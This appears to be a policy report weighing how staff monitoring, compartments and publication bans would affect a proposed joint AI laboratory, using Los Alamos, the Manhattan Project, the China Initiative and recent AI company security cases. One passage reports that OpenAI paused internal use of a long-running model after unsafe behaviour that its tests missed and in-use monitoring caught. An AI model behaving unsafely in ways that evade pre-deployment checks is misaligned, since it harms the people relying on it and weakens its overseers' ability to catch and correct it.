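After the Lee case, Congress required polygraph tests for staff in the most sensitive nuclear programmes, then widened the requirement so that it could have covered more than 20,000 people. Baker and Hamilton found strong opposition to the tests among scientists at Los Alamos, on philosophical and scientific grounds. They said the tests might be driving people out, but left that question to a study by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science.

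That study, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), explains why the scientists objected. It gives the example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and assumes a generous level of test accuracy. If examiners set the threshold so that eight of the ten spies fail, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so fewer than one in 100 of those who fail are spies. If examiners raise the threshold until only 39 loyal employees fail, eight of the ten spies pass.

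At a joint laboratory with 500 researchers and one spy, about 80 loyal people would fail at the first threshold. If the laboratory suspended each of them for two months while it investigated, it would lose about 13 years of research time, or just under 3 per cent of a year's work. That would be tolerable if everyone came back, but a good researcher who has been treated as a suspect may accept the next outside offer.

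Supporters of the polygraph reply that the prospect of a test may also deter spies from applying, and that people sometimes confess during the interview. The National Academies accepted that both effects could occur but found little good evidence of their size, and concluded that the test was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen employees. In 2003 the Energy Department proposed cutting the number of people covered to about 4,500. In 2006 it began requiring a specific reason to test most staff, though it kept random tests for some.

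### The Los Alamos shutdown of 2004

On 16 July 2004 the director of Los Alamos stopped nearly all work there because two classified computer disks appeared to be missing and a laser had injured an intern. Some activities resumed within weeks, but the laboratory did not fully reopen until late January 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC May Have to Chip In for Lab Closure*. Investigators eventually found that the disks had never existed. Someone had created bar codes for them, and an inventory listed the codes as disks. SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005) reports that the government refused to pay $14 million of the shutdown's costs, but that a senior official considered most of the expenses reasonable.

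Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, while the agency that oversees the laboratory gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) found neither figure accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time staff spent on safety reviews and training during the shutdown. The laboratory's budget was roughly $2.2 billion a year, so the estimates equal about three weeks and two months of spending. GAO also found that the shutdown had affected almost all of the most important programmes, but that they had since recovered.

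A pause of two months could matter more in AI. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, as the research group Epoch AI estimated for language models, a laboratory that missed two months of progress would need about 19 per cent more computation for the same result. This assumes the laboratory makes all its own advances and cannot catch up afterwards. Its chips would also lose value while idle, unless long training runs could continue without the staff. A pause would harm MAGIC, which would have no lawful rival, less than it would harm Belfield's partnership in its early phase.

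The effect on staffing is harder to isolate, because employees had two possible reasons to leave when retirements at Los Alamos rose in 2005. Many were furious with the director, who had publicly blamed a culture of ignoring rules. The government was also putting the contract to run the laboratory out to bid for the first time, and older staff feared for their pensions.

### Fear among Chinese-born scientists

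Better numbers exist for a later episode at American universities. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese theft of American secrets. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed links to Chinese institutions rather than spying, and several collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, analysed a survey, conducted from December 2021 to March 2022, of 1,304 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. Yet 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership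 in science.

Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, which would make these shares too high. The survey also had no comparison group and no earlier round, so it cannot show how much fear the China Initiative added. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than moving a family and a research group, and most of the Chinese-origin AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced stayed at American institutions through the same period.

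Data on actual moves show a smaller but real effect. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on scientific papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States. About 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and the share of those leaving who went to China rose from 48 to 67 per cent. Departures grew faster after 2018, but they had been rising for years as Chinese universities improved and offered more money. The pandemic also disrupted the last two years of the data.

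*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of political tension by comparing the careers of ethnically Chinese graduate students with those of others. Between 2016 and 2019 the Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, while those who did enter became only 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Suspicion apparently deterred newcomers more than it drove out people who had already settled. Some of those who avoided the United States went to other English-speaking countries, so a joint laboratory in Canada or Britain might attract researchers who would not join the same laboratory in California.

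None of these academics had agreed to work under secrecy. Researchers considering a joint laboratory would know about the monitoring in advance, and the most anxious would probably never apply. The laboratory could therefore lose many good researchers even if few staff resigned, as it could under a publication ban.

### The arrest at OpenAI

AI companies now face a similar argument about their own staff. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), company staff had found an audio recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan hid it there about two days earlier. He is charged with illegally intercepting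 conversations, not espionage, and faces a maximum sentence of five years.

The allegations remain unproven. In October a magistrate judge ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk after prosecutors cited frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). Former colleagues and company founders were among those who wrote 46 letters of support (Slashdot, *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee*, 2026). On 24 November the same judge approved release on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of stolen trade secrets or of work for Saudi Arabia, while prosecutors said their investigation was not complete (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). Prosecutors then asked a judge to revoke the release, with a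 hearing set for 3 December (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

Even if the allegations are true, the case gives mixed support to the usual remedies. Alfozan had lived in the United States for more than a decade and was a permanent resident, so the export rules on foreign employees would not have applied. A citizens-only rule would have excluded Alfozan, but also many loyal colleagues. Cleared staff at a weapons laboratory must report close or continuing contact with foreign nationals. That requirement might have drawn attention to the alleged royal contact earlier, but only if Alfozan had reported it. According to the Justice Department, the company relied on a search of the room and security cameras. Those measures can catch a citizen as easily as a foreigner, and they do not require the company to suspect anyone in advance.

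The public argument was mainly about nationality. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that prominent figures in the defence and investment industries, including Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, called for hiring American citizens. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, had argued the opposite in April, calling foreign staff a "national strategic asset" and asking for a faster route to citizenship. She estimated that only half of the world's 300 best AI researchers were American.

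After a Saudi employee's arrest, OpenAI staff had "tense conversations" about whether the government would press the company to stop hiring foreigners. The Washington Post's account of these conversations came from two anonymous employees and is quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). This resembles the start of the reaction at Los Alamos in 1999, when one person's arrest made others wonder about their own future. No report so far shows that foreign staff have resigned because of the OpenAI employee's arrest.

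### Companies that watch their own staff

The companies were already hiring people to look for spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures count new hires, not the size of the teams, and some of the work concerns outside hackers rather than colleagues.

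Some of the AI labs' security measures are aimed at their own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic also warned investors that spies apply for jobs under false names and that hostile states may put pressure on people after they join.

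These measures have not visibly stopped the companies from growing. Anthropic hired far more researchers and engineers than it lost in 2025, when it was already building its counterintelligence team. This is the best current evidence that AI researchers will tolerate some monitoring. But the companies' measures are lighter than those at a weapons laboratory, and high pay and valuable shares may persuade people to put up with them. Much of the monitoring is also too recent for its effect on departures to appear in the 2025 figures.

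### Whether the threat justifies the monitoring

Defenders of strict monitoring can point to proven cases. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential files about the company's AI computers while planning a business in China. Strider Technologies, which sells protection against state espionage, found in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos had returned to China to do research. Fifteen had been permanent staff. Most of the 162 have not been shown to have broken any law, but they took their expertise with them.

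These cases justify some monitoring but do not show which kind. Ding copied files over many months, and software that watches for unusual transfers is designed to catch this. The returning scientists moved openly. A polygraph or a bag search would not have stopped them, but better pay or a permanent visa might have. Monitoring behaviour also affects all staff equally, so it is less likely than suspicion based on origin to drive out the group that a laboratory would find hardest to replace.

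Defenders can also reply that the weapons laboratories survived. In 2012 a National Academies committee described the laboratories' relationship with the agency that oversees them as broken, and blamed a loss of trust and excessive supervision. Yet in its second report, in 2013, the committee found no problem with the quality of their science and engineering that would prevent them from certifying that American nuclear weapons work. Los Alamos has also hired thousands of people in the past decade, but many are technicians and builders for a programme to make plutonium bomb cores, so the total is weak evidence that it attracts the best physicists.

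### What keeps scientists at the weapons laboratories

Scientists accept the monitoring partly because these laboratories have machines that few other employers can offer. Livermore has one of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the first laser to produce more fusion energy than it delivered to the fuel, which it did in December 2022. A physicist who wants to study matter inside a nuclear explosion can do so almost nowhere else. MAGIC could attract researchers in a similar way, because it alone could train the largest models. Belfield's partnership could not do so at first, because private companies would have comparable computers.

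Baker and Hamilton write that many scientists chose Los Alamos because they believed its work was essential to their country. A joint laboratory would have to win loyalty to a group of states, some of them rivals. For many AI researchers, making a dangerous technology safe might be a stronger reason to join than national defence. Their loyalty could still fade if they felt that the laboratory regarded them as a security threat.

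The weapons laboratories also let people work there before they commit to secret research. Many scientists arrive as postdoctoral researchers on open projects, publish papers, and apply for a clearance once they know their colleagues. The 459 foreign nationals at Los Alamos worked only on open projects. A joint AI laboratory under the strictest rules would have little open research, so recruits could judge the monitoring only by reputation before joining and would face all of it from their first day.

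Job security would be the hardest attraction to copy. Los Alamos has existed since 1943, and a scientist there can reasonably expect to stay until retirement. A new laboratory would depend on a treaty that a change of government could end. Monitoring would also put its staff at greater personal risk. A physicist who loses a clearance can usually teach or join a company, whereas MAGIC's non-compete clauses would keep a dismissed researcher out of similar AI work. Fear of that exclusion might discourage staff from resigning, but also from admitting a mistake or reporting a colleague's.

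## Dividing staff into compartments and the pace of experiments

Researchers whose compartment bars them from reading another group's notes or borrowing its code will usually take longer to get from an idea to a result, even if they accept the monitoring and never think of leaving. No one seems to have measured this delay in an AI laboratory. The best evidence comes from the wartime atomic bomb project, an experiment with programmers, and a few reports from inside OpenAI.

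### How a research cycle gets longer

Suppose a researcher at a joint laboratory selects training text. A new filter makes small models better at mathematics, but their training sometimes becomes unstable. In an open company, the researcher would describe the problem in a shared channel and might have an answer within the hour. In a divided laboratory, the person who solved the same problem last spring may belong to the model design compartment. The researcher has to ask their own manager, who then asks a manager in that compartment, and both managers may know too little about the work to see that the two problems are the same.

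Dividing 300 researchers into six compartments of 50 would cut the number of pairs who could discuss their work from 44,850 (300 × 299 / 2) to 7,350 (6 × (50 × 49 / 2)), or about 16 per cent of the original. This calculation is illustrative, as are the others below, and it exaggerates the loss because most of the 44,850 pairs would have had nothing to discuss. A researcher who regularly consults 20 colleagues, 16 of them in the same compartment, could no longer consult the other four. Managers can also pass information between compartments, and letting the six compartment heads talk to one another would link every compartment while adding only 15 pairs.

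The count also weights every conversation equally, although a few save months of work. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls visiting the bomb project's Chicago groups as a young physicist to learn about their problems. He suggested a different method to one group, which solved in half an hour a problem it had worked on for three months. The story flatters Feynman, but it shows a weakness of need-to-know rules, because nobody could have justified the conversation in advance by naming the fact that the group needed from him.

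Once the researcher finds the right person, somebody has to approve the access. AI Frontiers reports that after Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began to require two authorised people to sign off on high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. This makes it harder for one insider to steal data, but the researcher must wait for two people to approve.

If approvals add two days to a five-day experiment, the researcher completes about 71 per cent as many experiments. The same two days would cut the number of one-day experiments by two-thirds, but the number of month-long training runs by only 6 per cent. A fixed wait therefore reduces output by a larger proportion when tools speed up the experiment itself.

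This calculation leaves out the other work people can do while they wait. Someone with two unrelated projects may lose little time by switching to the second. Many cycles would also need no new permission. If only one in five needed it, the average cycle would take 5.4 days and the researcher would keep 93 per cent of the original pace. However, some researchers will stop asking for permission and run less useful experiments that don't need it, so they would complete just as many cycles but learn less from them.

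Isolated computers also cause delays. A researcher can install a software library on an ordinary machine in minutes, but if the machine has no outside connection, security staff must first check the library for malicious code and then transfer it. Each compartment may also keep its own copy of the training code, so an improvement made in one reaches the others only after someone transfers it and adapts it to their versions.

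Getting results out can also be slow, because an official may need to inspect a large file of measurements from inside a model in case it reveals something about the model's weights. This would particularly burden safety researchers, who often need to test the newest model in many ways and study its internal workings. By contrast, a researcher who filters text can do much of the work on a small model. MAGIC's restrictions could therefore slow safety research, which is MAGIC's main purpose, more than other work.

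Compartments also stop groups from hearing about each other's failed experiments. Suppose each of six groups has an independent 30 per cent chance of trying the same bad idea. On average they will make 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 attempts. If everyone heard about the first failure in time, there would be at most one attempt. The chance of that attempt is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88 per cent, so the average would be about 0.9, which makes the other 0.9 redundant.

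The true number would be lower if the compartments followed subject lines, because a group that prepares data has little reason to test a new model design. It would be higher if the groups had all read the same papers and tended to try the same ideas. Some repetition is useful because a programming mistake can make a good idea fail a test. If that happens in 20 per cent of tests, two independent tests would both reject the same good idea only 4 per cent of the time.

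The worst delays may come from errors that nobody notices until late. A researcher who can read only one part of the code cannot see that another part handles the data differently. Each compartment's tests may pass, and the mistake may appear only when engineers combine the parts for a full training run. It can then waste weeks of work on a large share of the laboratory's computers.

### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's colloquium

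The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used both strict compartments and fairly open discussion. General Groves insisted that staff be told only what they needed to know for their work. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes rules that put staff in small teams where possible and barred them from inspecting or discussing other teams' work. Officials split up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person could learn much about the whole.

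Groves believed that compartments also made people more efficient, because they had to "stick to their knitting". He had a point, since a physicist who reads every group's reports has less time for experiments. But many of the scientists disagreed. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos, resigned in April 1943 after about a month, complaining that the policy amounted to working with "three hands tied behind your back". According to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, Oppenheimer never managed to replace him.

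Sites needed detailed agreements to exchange information. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could share. It had to benefit the work at both places, and only named people could exchange it. For the most sensitive subjects, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules might be too strict.

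Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos differently inside its fence. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* explains that anyone could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, though it urged people to think before they spoke. In May 1943, at the physicist Hans Bethe's suggestion, it started a colloquium where scientists discussed the bomb's technical problems. The meetings soon became weekly.

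Groves called the Los Alamos colloquium a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the work would better understand why it had to stay secret. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves also forbade discussion of engineering details at other sites and of production schedules, although the laboratory needed to know when its material would arrive.

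Free discussion carried a risk, since Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were both spying from inside the laboratory. Tighter compartments might have limited what they learned, but Fuchs would still have known much of it from his own work. Keeping technicians out of the colloquium did not stop David Greenglass, an Army machinist, from spying.

Feynman gives the most striking figures on how informing ordinary staff could speed up their work. Young Army technicians were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing their purpose, and had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them the purpose, they finished nine in three months, a ninefold increase in pace. They worked longer hours and invented better methods, which Feynman credits to their new interest in the work. But Feynman had also just taken over the group, and it learned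 to run several problems through the machines at once, so telling the technicians the purpose may not explain the whole increase.

### The danger at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, the Manhattan Project separated uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from ordinary uranium. The workers did not know what the material was for. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the Oak Ridge staff kept getting the measurement wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to go and see why, but the Army at first refused because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place.

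When Segrè finally visited the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through it. They told him they would handle the purified material in the same way. Army officials knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed people nearby, although there would not have been an atomic explosion like a bomb's.

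Oppenheimer sent Feynman to inspect the plant, where Feynman found more hazards, including boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of a wall. The fixes were simple, such as spacing the boxes further apart and adding cadmium to solutions to absorb neutrons. An officer asked Feynman to give the staff the rules without the physics behind them. Feynman refused because he thought people could not follow the rules reliably unless they understood them. A colonel agreed after about five minutes.

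Feynman told this story some thirty years later, and his claim that the plant would otherwise have blown up is impossible to test. But the barrier clearly created a danger, because the people who stored the plant's uranium did not know the physics, and those who did could not see how it was stored. An AI laboratory could make the same kind of mistake if researchers who found a dangerous ability in a model could not tell the engineers who ran it every day.

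A milder case occurred at Los Alamos. In May 1943 a committee that Groves had appointed noted that the laboratory had learned of uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, more or less by accident. The committee recommended more regular technical contact with the rest of the project. Uranium hydride proved a poor choice for a bomb, so the poor communication probably did little harm, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

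### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the American programme, gave the boldest estimate of the delay. He told a congressional committee after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said scientists failed to realise that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb because "the two two's were in a different compartment".

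Szilard had personal reasons to blame the policy. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* recounts that Groves drafted a letter in October 1942 proposing to intern him as an enemy alien, and later kept him under surveillance even though it found nothing. But Szilard objected to barriers between people on the same project, not to secrecy as such. In 1939 he had urged physicists not to publish their results on chain reactions.

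The missed insight probably dates from 1940 and 1941, before Groves took charge but when federal rules already required compartments. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in early 1940 that a small amount of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941, he found that Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, had locked British reports in a safe without showing them to the other members. This supports Szilard's general point, though one chairman's excessive caution is not quite the same as a system of compartments.

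The figure of eighteen months is much harder to accept. Even if American scientists had reached the conclusion eighteen months sooner, the government would have had to pay for enormous factories before the country was at war. Oak Ridge did not produce enough uranium-235 for one bomb until July 1945. An earlier insight might have brought the schedule forward by some months, but Szilard gave no calculation to show that the delay in understanding delayed the bomb by the same amount.

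Other scientists made more moderate criticisms. James Franck, who worked in Chicago, said in September 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but that the project had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Because Franck accepted the need for the policy, his view of these losses carries more weight than Szilard's, but he did not quantify them.

### Why the bomb's speed proves little

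The Manhattan Project used compartments and still designed and built working bombs in less than three years, but this is limited evidence that compartments don't slow research. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) stresses that the scientists' work was crucial but was one of many critical parts of the project. At its peak the project employed nearly 129,000 people, most of whom built or ran plants, and compartments hinder that work much less than they hinder the search for new ideas.

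The plants also set the timetable, because the bombs could not be ready before there was enough uranium and plutonium. If compartments had made a design group finish a month late, but still a month before the plutonium was ready, the final date would not have changed. Similarly, compartments would delay an AI laboratory less if its researchers spent much of their time waiting for computers.

The project also had the resources to pursue several solutions at once. Los Alamos first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. A small group led by Seth Neddermeyer studied implosion, in which explosives squeeze the material from all sides, though at first almost nobody else thought it would work. In 1944 measurements showed that the gun would not work with plutonium, and the laboratory reorganised around implosion. Los Alamos was the site where scientists talked most freely,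 so its success with implosion is poor evidence for dividing researchers into compartments.

Groves relaxed the Manhattan Project's security rules when they threatened the schedule. Oppenheimer had past Communist associations, but Groves ordered his clearance and later wrote that speed had been "paramount". The project's record therefore reflects the combined effects of compartments, exceptions to the rules, money and urgency, and there was no similar project without compartments to compare it with.

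### A programming contest with and without sharing

Historical cases don't provide a direct comparison, but an experiment can. For *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, and randomly divided them into three groups of about 244 with similar skill ratings. Participants had two weeks to write a program that would quickly and accurately identify the parts of genetic sequences, a real problem from Harvard Medical School.

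In one group, participants could see every submitted program immediately. In another, they could see one another's scores but not their programs. A third group shared programs only in the second week. Each group had the same prize money, but when participants shared code, half of it went to people whose earlier work had helped the winners. Three experts then classified every program by the combination of techniques it used.

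| Result | No sharing | Sharing in second week | Sharing throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score (100 = best in the contest) | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The group that shared throughout produced the best program with less than a third as many submissions as the isolated group. Of the 33 people who submitted, 30 had looked at others' programs, about 34 programs each on average. They soon concentrated on the approaches that worked and improved them together. Sharing mainly helped the leaders, since the median score was slightly lower than without it.

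Isolation also had an advantage. The group without sharing tried 27 approaches, compared with 19 in the sharing group, and its members reported working 14 hours each rather than 10. Part of the extra variety came from making more submissions, since the isolated group tried one approach for every 12 submissions and the sharing group tried one for every five. But seeing others' code also seems to have narrowed people's search, because those who shared tried an average of 1.67 approaches each, compared with 1.96 for those who worked in isolation.

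When the obvious approach cannot solve the problem, a laboratory where everyone copies whoever is currently ahead may still spend its time perfecting that approach. The Innovation Growth Lab, summarising the experiment, suggests that early sharing is more useful when an effective solution already exists and that isolation may be better when none does. By that reasoning, compartments would do most harm to the steady improvement of training methods and might help the search for an entirely new way to make models safe.

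Boudreau and Lakhani warn against treating the higher score as a general result. They ran each arrangement only once, so one exceptional programmer could have changed the outcome. However, the mixed group's scores and number of approaches mostly fell between those of the other two groups. The contest also differs from a joint laboratory in ways that could make compartments either more or less harmful than its results suggest. Salaried researchers would have less reason than contestants to stop working when others could use their ideas. A compartment of 50 people can also share ideas internally, whereas the isolated contestants worked alone.

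The contestants all worked on the same problem, with a public ranking, so the organisers could compare every approach and pick the best. Researchers in separate compartments might lack this advantage. In a laboratory, variety helps only if someone can see the results from all the compartments and move people to the most promising work. Senior managers could do this, but they would need to understand the technical details of every group's experiments.

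### Compartments at OpenAI

OpenAI has used compartments for some of its most important research. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported on a policy of "information tenting", under which staff could discuss a project only with colleagues who also had access to it. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, says the policy limited access to sensitive algorithms and new products. It covered o1, codenamed Strawberry, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the company also protected its model weights by keeping internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

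Accounts of how this affected the work give little detail. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but gives no example or estimate. One person close to the company told the Financial Times that people at first had access to everything or nothing, and that the company later became more selective about what each person could see. This suggests that some of the early difficulty came from crude rules that managers could improve. The articles all rely on the same Financial Times report and its unnamed sources, so they do not confirm one another.

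It is also unclear how much the compartments protected. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI tightened security faster after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Separating employees can protect unpublished training methods, but it does not prevent distillation, because anyone who can use a public product can collect its answers. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investing in security to lead the industry, and denied that it was reacting to a particular breach.

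The o1 project shows that a team can do important research inside a compartment, but we don't know how long the work would have taken without one. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first offered a version of o1 to the public, so secrecy gave OpenAI at most a short lead after the release. Rivals might have caught up sooner, though, if they had known the method earlier.

In 2026 OpenAI also restricted its own staff, in response to unsafe behaviour by a model rather than a fear of spies. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company paused internal use of the model, which was designed to work for long periods, and restored limited access in July. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, so the pause deprived staff of a powerful research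 tool.

OpenAI's tests before deployment missed the behaviour, and the company discovered it by monitoring the model while staff used it for real work. Limiting a new model to one compartment would reduce the harm it could do, but fewer people would try it on the varied tasks that can expose such failures.

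## Closing off exchange with outside researchers

A publication ban would prevent outside AI researchers from reading the laboratory's work, although its staff could still read any paper or code that outsiders released. Nobody outside could point out a mistake, develop an idea further or apply it to a problem that the laboratory had not considered.

If the laboratory kept its research secret, it could still draw on the public literature while contributing little to it, but it would no longer learn from what outside researchers did with its ideas. Suppose it finds a way to train models with less computation. If it published the method, university groups would try it on other kinds of data, and some would report where it failed or how to make it more efficient. If it kept the method secret, its own staff would have to do that work or go without it.

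The public literature would also become less useful to the laboratory over time. Outsiders would keep improving public methods while the laboratory improved its own, and after a few years public results might not apply to the laboratory's methods. For example, a technique that stabilizes training for one model design can be useless for another.

A worldwide halt would reduce the amount of published research. Under MAGIC's limit on training runs, nobody outside the lab could test whether a new method still worked on larger models, and some researchers would probably move to other fields. Work on theory and small models would continue. Belfield's partnership would have this effect only once it had absorbed the private projects.

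### What outside experts catch

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which the government would hold spare keys. Its encryption method was secret. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) recalls that Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside the government, found a serious vulnerability in the system. The administration eventually abandoned the chip.

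A recent case shows how quickly outsiders can help. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers a set of AI-found results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new "post-quantum" encryption standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and the cryptographers released CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. They explained that the main attack needs a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. They also expected other researchers to improve the attack soon, and recommended that users choose the strongest settings they could support.

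Even with AI, a secret laboratory would need to employ experts of this kind or clear them as consultants. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that some attacks are easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. A small speed-up of an impractical attack is harder to check. A computer can verify the proof, but a human expert often has to check that it proves the right theorem.

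### Patents kept secret in the Second World War

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret, and it withheld their patents while the order lasted. Applicants who disobeyed could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to study how secrecy affects later invention. The office had issued 11,182 of them by June 1945, about one for every 25 patents filed. It lifted almost all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. The end of the war determined that date, so the release did not depend on how promising each invention was.

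Four agencies reviewed the applications. Any one of them could bring about a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it, and officials tended to be cautious. A joint laboratory that let every member state block a paper would also be biased toward secrecy, and more governments could object.

Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, along with about 20,000 that officials had reviewed and left open. Patents that stayed secret for a long time received fewer citations than those kept secret for less time, mainly because other firms cited them less. Gross found no such gap among the applications that officials had left open, which makes it less likely that subject matter alone explains the result. Measures based on the text of later patents also pointed to less follow-on invention. Gross suggests that the policy may have "wiped out a full generation" of follow-on invention.

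Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It occurred mostly among firms without government research contracts and was weaker among large firms. Part of this effect would not apply to a joint laboratory, because its salaried researchers would not count on income from patents. They might still prefer topics on which they expected permission to publish.

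The policy also seems to have kept information out of print. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, such as "radar" and "fission", spread through books and other patents only after 1945. But this test measures public writing, so it cannot show what spies learned. Gross also left out patents from the Manhattan Project, which MAGIC cites as its precedent, because they stayed secret after the general release.

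### Journals that stopped crossing borders in 1914

The First World War cut many scientists off from journals published on the other side, and an Allied boycott of German and Austrian scientists continued into the 1920s. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger used this break to measure the value of reading foreign research. They compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading work from abroad with those whose fields had relied on leading work from home. The war took money and people from both groups, so a difference between them is better evidence of the effect of lost access than a general fall in output would be.

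After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that led to Nobel nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. Output fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 per cent of papers as among those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

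Unlike these scientists, staff at a secret laboratory could still read what others published. The study is more relevant to outside researchers, who would lose access to the laboratory's discoveries. If the laboratory produced most of the field's best work, hiding it could do far more harm than hiding an equal number of ordinary papers. The result would also apply to the laboratory's own staff if a worldwide halt left them with little frontier research to read.

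### Cheaper access to engineered mice

In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) studied a case in which barriers to using and sharing research materials were lowered. The chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to two kinds of genetically engineered mice. One kind was prone to cancer, and the other let biologists switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont's terms discouraged academics from using the mice, partly because it wanted a share in products that came from their research. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with the company that let academics use and share the mice on much easier terms.

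The study found that, after the agreements, citations to papers that had introduced these mice rose relative to citations to papers that had introduced other engineered mice. Much of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not worked with the mice before, and from new lines of research. A count of missing papers may therefore understate the harm of closing off a tool, because the owner also loses ideas that its own staff would have been unlikely to try.

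### How far these results apply to machine learning

All three studies suggest that access helps later research, but none provides a percentage that a joint laboratory could use in its plans. Machine learning moves much faster than the fields they cover. A researcher can post a method online and see others test it within days, whereas a wartime patent took years to influence products. A year of secrecy would therefore block more rounds of outside work in AI than in those fields, and the protected idea would be more likely to be out of date by the end of the year.

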